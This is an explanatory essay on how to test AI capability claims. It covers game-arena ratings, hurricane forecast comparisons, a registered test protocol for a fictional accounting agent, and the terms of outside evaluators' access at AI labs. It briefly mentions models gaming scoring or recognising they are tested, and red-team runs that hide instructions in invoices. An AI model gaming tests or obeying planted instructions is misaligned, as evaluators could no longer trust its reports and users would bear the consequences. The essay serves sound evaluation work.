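The difference between games is larger still, and a model that was good at chess was not always good at poker. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess and lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 was eighth at chess and fourth at poker. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about zero when they are unrelated. It is 0.16 for the ten models that played both chess and poker, and 0.62 for the eight that played both chess and Werewolf. These figures are rough because there are so few models.

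Gemini 3 Pro's cautious style may be part of the explanation. It raised with only 53 percent of its hands from the button, the seat that acts first before the shared cards appear, and folded 44 percent of the time when an opponent raised from there. Professionals consider this too timid for a two-player game. GPT-5.2, which won the most, rarely folded to such raises. But bold play was not enough to win, since GPT-5 mini raised with 98 percent of its hands and lost the most.

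Other poker tests help show which results to trust. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* covers PokerBattle, an earlier five-day event in which o3 beat eight other models. Each model played about 3,800 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the tests of AIVAT, the 95 percent interval would extend about 41 big blinds per 100 hands either side of a model's result. That is almost as much as GPT-5.2's winning margin in Game Arena. GPT-5.2 also came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a separate 20,000-hand test with 17 models at ten-seat tables, so its lead is not only an effect of Game Arena's rules.

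### What can go wrong with ratings

Ratings depend on who takes part. Without GPT-5 mini in the poker round robin, every other model's average would have been different, and perhaps the order too. Companies also replace their models every few months. The results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in September 2026 do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. Once a company withdraws a model, evaluators can compare it with newer ones only through opponents that have played both.

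The organisers also learned almost nothing from many of Game Arena's chess games. Gemini 3 Pro's rating is 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2's, so its expected score in their 40 games was more than 39.9 points. But 40 games were far too few to show whether Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash was stronger. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want to schedule more games between closely matched models. Stockfish's sequential test shows how many games this approach can save.

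A rating by itself does not show how strong an entrant is by human standards. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, which is why that model's interval has no width. The other ratings are relative to that zero, so even the leader could in principle be a beginner. To get a rough idea of the models' strength, the organisers also matched them against weakened versions of Stockfish with known CCRL ratings. CCRL ratings come from games between programs, however, so the link to human ratings is indirect. Chessdom calls 1,686 an estimated human rating for o3, the best of eight language models, and points out that a program needs about 3,000 to enter TCEC. That makes o3 a very weak player compared with programs built for chess. If the two scales were the same, it would score about one point in every 2,000 games against a program rated 3,000.

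Rating systems with a single number also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C by a predictable margin. This can fail badly. For example, KataGo easily beats amateurs, amateurs beat an opponent that researchers trained against KataGo, and that opponent beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can match all three results.

Apparent circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can also be due to chance. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 Werewolf games, they found an average of two circles among the eight models. In samples of 31,472 games the average fell to 0.05, and the real data had none. An unexpected win by one model over another is therefore only a reason to play more games.

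Developers can also prepare for a contest they know is coming. On a chatbot leaderboard, some did this by privately testing many versions of a model. In a game, they can train on the published records. Elon Musk wrote before the 2025 chess final that his company had "spent almost no effort on chess", and if that is true, Grok 4's rating was at least a fair measure of what it had learned from ordinary training. Once companies start to train for chess, a higher rating may mean only that they have done so. New games help for a while. Opponents that keep improving also help, because a model cannot reach a perfect score and stop.

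Even an accurate rating may be too simple. *Poker Arena*, a 2026 paper, criticises game benchmarks for combining different kinds of reasoning into one number. It had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and measured nine skills separately, such as choosing the size of a bet. These measurements can help explain why a model wins, but neither they nor a rank can show whether it would also be good at, for example, pricing insurance. Game Arena's organisers think that games test skills useful in finance and disaster planning, but the weak relation between chess and poker performance suggests that evaluators should test models directly on such work.

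### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasts suit sustained comparison because they can soon be checked against what happened. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each Atlantic storm every six hours. It later calculates the track error, which is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and the intensity error, which is the difference in maximum wind speed. Two sets of forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same storms at the same times. The errors are in miles and knots, so no rating is needed, and the official forecasts provide a human standard.

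The center has used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, since June 2025. That November, Eric Berger reported in *Ars Technica* on a preliminary analysis of the Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami. The DeepMind model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American global model. It also regularly beat the official forecasts, which experts make after studying many models.

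In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts for the next season's storms, up to September 6, 2026. DeepMind's model again predicted the storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

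This is strong evidence for a superiority claim about storm tracks. The model had to forecast each storm's track before anyone knew it, and nobody could choose which storms to show. Official forecasters could also see the model's output before issuing their own forecasts, so they could have matched it by copying.

However, the samples are smaller than they look. A storm that lasts a week produces dozens of forecasts, but if a model misjudges the winds steering the storm, most of its forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Counting storms is safer, and the 2025 Atlantic season had only 13 named storms. In a comparison of two models on 13 storms, one would have to do better on at least ten for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. Many storms also don't last long enough to test a five-day forecast. Lowry's comparison stopped just before the usual peak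 of the season, so it missed many of that year's storms.

Because the results from the two seasons agree, luck is a much less likely explanation than it would be with either season alone. But the results cover only tracks and wind speeds. The center's forecasters also decide where to issue warnings, and the comparison does not test how well a model would do that.

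## How to design a test of a capability claim

Hurricane forecasters get a new test with every storm, and no developer can choose which storms form. Office work has no ready-made test like this, so someone has to design one. Suppose a company releases a video of its AI agent closing a small firm's accounts for the month. Over five working days, the agent matches several hundred payments to invoices, emails staff and suppliers about missing paperwork, and writes a report for the finance director. The company says its agent does this "reliably".

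The company and its agent are fictional, but claims like this are common. If the video is genuine, it supports an existence claim. To test the reliability claim, the company has to make several decisions before the first run, each of which prevents a particular error.

### State the claim

"Reliably" could mean 70 percent of the time or 99.9 percent, so the company first has to choose a success rate and a kind of task. It might claim that version 3.1 of the agent correctly closes the monthly accounts of at least 90 percent of firms with 20 to 100 employees, within five working days and without a person doing any of the work.

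It also has to define "correctly". The agent must match every payment to the right invoice or list it as unmatched, change no record without permission, and deliver the report by Friday evening. Two accountants grade the results without knowing who or what did the work. Writing the definition down before the test prevents the company from deciding afterwards that a report with three wrong payments was good enough.

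### Freeze the version and the harness

The company then stops changing the agent, including its model, prompts, tools, memory settings and spending limit. If engineers fix a fault after the twelfth run, the later runs test a different agent, and the overall success rate doesn't measure the performance of either version. They may fix the fault, but they then have to restart the test and report the abandoned runs as well.

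The harness needs freezing as much as the model, since a change of harness was enough to reverse a ranking on ARC-AGI-3.

### Let someone else draw the tasks

The developer knows which accounts suit its agent, and could choose easy ones without meaning to. An outside accounting firm should therefore collect anonymised accounts from a few hundred businesses and draw the test cases at random after the developer has handed over the frozen version. People playing the staff and suppliers answer the agent's emails from a script, so that no run gets extra help.

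Each run should use a different business, because the claim is about firms in general and forty runs on one firm's books would show only how dependably the agent handles that firm. Random selection can't correct for an unrepresentative pool. If only businesses with tidy accounts volunteer, the result applies only to businesses of that kind.

### Fix the number of runs

A perfect record must cover at least 29 runs to support a success rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent one-sided confidence. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed 29 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. For 28 runs the probability is 5.2 percent, which is above the 5 percent limit. If the company wants to allow one failure, it needs 46 runs, because the same agent would then fail at most once with probability 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 4.8 percent.

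At $1,000 a run, roughly what the iPhone app test cost, the choice looks like this:

| Result needed to pass | Cost | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | $29,000 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| At least 45 of 46 | $46,000 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| At least 59 of 61 | $61,000 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

All three tests protect the public about equally well against an agent that only just reaches 90 percent. The longer tests mainly protect the company, because an agent that works 95 percent of the time, which is better than the company claims, would fail the shortest test about three times in four.

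Suppose the company chooses 46 runs. It should publish in advance what each result will mean:

- With no failures or one, the test supports the claim.
- With nine or more, it refutes the claim, because an agent with a 90 percent success rate would fail that often less than 4 percent of the time.
- With two to eight, the claim remains open, and the company should report what the runs do support. For example, 42 successes in 46 runs support a rate of at least 81 percent.

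The company must also set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans 29 runs but extends the test to 46 if it sees one failure, hoping for no more. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would pass 7.2 percent of the time. If the company also allows an extension to 61 runs after a second failure, the figure rises to 9 percent, nearly twice the error rate it advertises. A sequential test like Stockfish's avoids this problem. The company can also stop a 46-run test at the second failure without raising the error rate, since the agent can no longer pass, but it then learns much less about whether the true rate is 85 percent or 40 percent.

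### Register the plan

A private test plan does little to prevent misleading results, because the company can still change it or rerun the whole test. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has only a 4.7 percent chance of passing the 29-run test on a single attempt, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Under advance registration, the company places a dated copy of the plan in a public registry before the first run and later reports the result there, whatever it is. The registry also has to list any tests the company abandoned.

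*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, recommends that evaluators set out their analysis and reporting plan before they run the test and try the test on a small scale. It also recommends checking whether the model could have seen the tasks, could game the scoring or might recognise that it is being tested. The small-scale trial can reveal broken logins and ambiguous instructions. Evaluators should report its runs but not count them among the 46.

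The accounting firm can keep the tasks secret at registration by publishing a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. It can release the files after the test.

### Record every attempt and every intervention

Runs go wrong in ways that nobody planned for, and each surprise gives the company a chance to discard a failure. The plan should sort human interventions into kinds before anyone knows which would be convenient:

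- A person may do what the law or the bank requires a person to do, such as approving a payment. This does not affect the result.
- If a person corrects the agent's work or tells it what to do next, the run is a failure, even if the accounts end up right.
- If the harness crashes, the run is a failure, because customers would use the same harness.
- If the testers' own equipment breaks, they repeat the run with a newly drawn business. Someone who has not seen how the run was going makes that decision.

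Dropping a broken run can change the test's result. For example, 45 successes in 46 runs meets the standard, but 44 in 45 just misses it. The company should keep the logs of all runs, including the broken ones, so that others can check how the testers classified them.

### Have others look for failures

Randomly drawn accounts show how the agent does in an ordinary month. They probably contain few forged invoices, and none from someone who has studied the agent. KataGo won thousands of ordinary games without exposing the weakness that an opponent built to beat it found. So a second team should spend perhaps ten further runs trying to make the agent fail. They might send a fake email about a supplier's new bank details, hide an instruction in the text of an invoice, or have a manager confidently give the wrong figure.

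These runs test robustness, and the company should report them separately. The team chose the cases because they were hard, so adding them to the 46 would make the agent look worse than it is in ordinary use. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but ten failed attacks are much weaker evidence that there is none, because a later attacker may try something better.

### Keep the system available

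After the test, the company keeps version 3.1 and its harness running for a stated period, perhaps a year, and lets outsiders test it on accounts they choose. This prevents a repeat of what followed Deep Blue's win, when nobody could check the objections. The accounting firm should also hold back some of its cases for retests, since a developer can train on any case it has seen. Reproducing a test may also require access to the model's weights, as Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out in a talk covered by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company that will not share the weights can still run the frozen version for outsiders, but they have to trust that it is the version originally tested.

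### What five runs can support

A company with $5,000 can afford only five runs. If the agent succeeds in all five, the result supports a success rate of at least 55 percent. Four successes support at least 34 percent, and three support at least 19 percent. An agent that fails 30 percent of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

Five runs can refute the 90 percent claim if it is badly exaggerated, though they can't support it. If the agent's true success rate were 90 percent, the chance of three or more failures in five runs would be less than 1 percent.

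The company could word a perfect result like this: "In five registered runs, on accounts that an outside firm drew at random, version 3.1 closed the books correctly each time. This supports a success rate of at least 55 percent, with 95 percent one-sided confidence." It should not write "100 percent success rate", even with the number of runs in a footnote.

### Choosing a human comparison group

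If the company also says that its agent is better than a bookkeeper, it is making a superiority claim, which needs results from bookkeepers. Even without that claim, a human baseline would help buyers interpret the 90 percent figure, which would be impressive if professionals managed 80 percent of these accounts within a week, but poor if they managed 99 percent.

The choice of people to compare the agent with can decide the result, as it did with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Students would be easy to recruit, but the agent could beat them too easily. The company's own staff may know what the graders want. The fairest group is probably working bookkeepers with a stated minimum of experience. The outside firm should recruit them and pay their normal rates. They should have the same files, deadline and scripted correspondents as the agent, and the same accountants should grade their work.

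*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what to report about such a group, and most of the list also applies to tests of office work. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also give their performance statistics, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and describe another point of reference. The fictional company could use the error rates that auditors find in ordinary firms' accounts.

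Suppose the agent succeeded with 45 of 46 sets of accounts. The difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level if bookkeepers succeeded with 37, but not if they succeeded with 42. The test would need about 200 sets of accounts on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 80 percent. Forty-six weeks of professional work may also cost more than the agent's runs. A company that can't afford the comparison can still report its agent's success rate, but it should drop the claim that the agent is better than people.

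### Who runs the test

A developer that runs its own test can grade generously or keep quiet about a bad result. Using an outside evaluator reduces that temptation, if the contract lets the evaluator see enough and publish what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI both made agreements with outside evaluators in late 2026. Those evaluators study the risks of advanced models, a much broader job than grading accounts, but their agreements also cover access and publication.

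In October, Anthropic gave equipment, desks and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Their access was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, but otherwise encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

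OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

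| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, with a few exceptions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Information in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
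| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | The access it actually received | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are better for the public on both access and redaction, though Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

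In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx similarly objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. In her view, interviews with employees help outside researchers find out what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

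The two companies also differ on delaying publication. Anthropic can't block METR from publishing, and 春夏冬's account mentions no right to postpone a report. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, during which it can ask assessors to wait. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes little sense for a success rate, because customers are relying on the faulty agent in the meantime.

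The written terms of a review are only a rough guide to how much readers will see. METR published a review of Anthropic's safety work on October 20 under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it, and Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5 under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

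METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from an evaluator's conclusions even when they can't see the evidence, but they have to take more on trust.

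Funding is another difficulty. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI is covering only computing and facilities. Anthropic is directly funding evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, although it maintains that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A firm as large as Accenture can survive losing one client, but it still has a reason to keep that client happy.

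To test the accounting agent, the evaluator needs much less access than METR has, only enough to run the frozen version and read its logs. The contract should therefore be stricter about publication. The company pays in full before the first run. It may redact personal data and trade secrets, but not the number of runs, the number of successes or the description of any failure. The evaluator publishes within 30 days of the last run, whatever the result.

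### Is the protocol worth the trouble?

A company can finish 46 week-long runs in a week or two by having copies of the agent work on different accounts at the same time. Developers may object that the test is too slow, but it would take most of a year only if the runs were done one after another. Staggering the start dates slightly is better, because a single internet failure could otherwise ruin many runs at once, and the runs would no longer be independent. Collecting accounts and hiring graders takes longer, but the company can do both while it is still building the agent.

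A better objection is the cost of repeated runs. For something like Anthropic's $20,000 compiler experiment, 29 runs would cost $580,000, and few people would pay that to support the word "reliably" in an announcement. The company can instead describe what happened and leave the word out. For office work, testing usually costs less than being wrong. For example, an accounting practice with 80 client firms might close 960 sets of monthly accounts a year. If each failure costs $500 to fix, an agent that works 70 percent of the time instead of 90 will cost the practice an extra $96,000 a year, about twice the price of the 46 runs.

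Bad agents also take few runs to reject. One that fails half the time will, on average, fail the 29-run test by its second run. A company that calls its agent reliable has presumably run it many times already. If it kept proper records, it can publish them with little effort, though outsiders would still want a test on tasks that the company did not choose.

The last objection is that a new model will appear before anyone has read the results. The measured success rate applies only to version 3.1, and a test that takes longer than the gap between releases is little help to buyers. But the accounts, scripts, grading rules and registered plan can be reused. The next version can attempt fresh cases from the same pool, and the company pays mainly for the runs and the grading. If version 3.1 is still available, running both versions on the same new cases shows directly whether the update helped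 or broke something.

### A reduced version for urgent decisions

Suppose the accounting practice loses its bookkeepers and has two weeks to decide whether to use the agent. It can keep the parts of the protocol that take little time:

1. Write down the claim, the definition of success and the meaning of each possible result, and send a dated copy to someone outside the practice.
2. Record the agent's version and settings, and ask the developer not to change them.
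3. Draw five of the 80 clients at random and run the agent on copies of their accounts, all in the same week.
4. Have an accountant grade the results, and count every attempt and every rescue.
5. Spend one day trying to trick the agent with fake invoices and emails.

Five successes in the first five runs would justify using the agent with an accountant checking all its work, but not leaving it alone. If it fails three or more of the five, the practice should hire a bookkeeper. If the practice planned for this from the start, it can count the supervised work as the rest of the 46-run test. Over the next month it draws another 41 clients at random, and the accountant records whether the agent would have succeeded without corrections. If the agent fails at most once in all 46 runs, the practice has good evidence that this version works at least 90 percent of the time for clients like its own,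 and can consider checking only a sample of its work.
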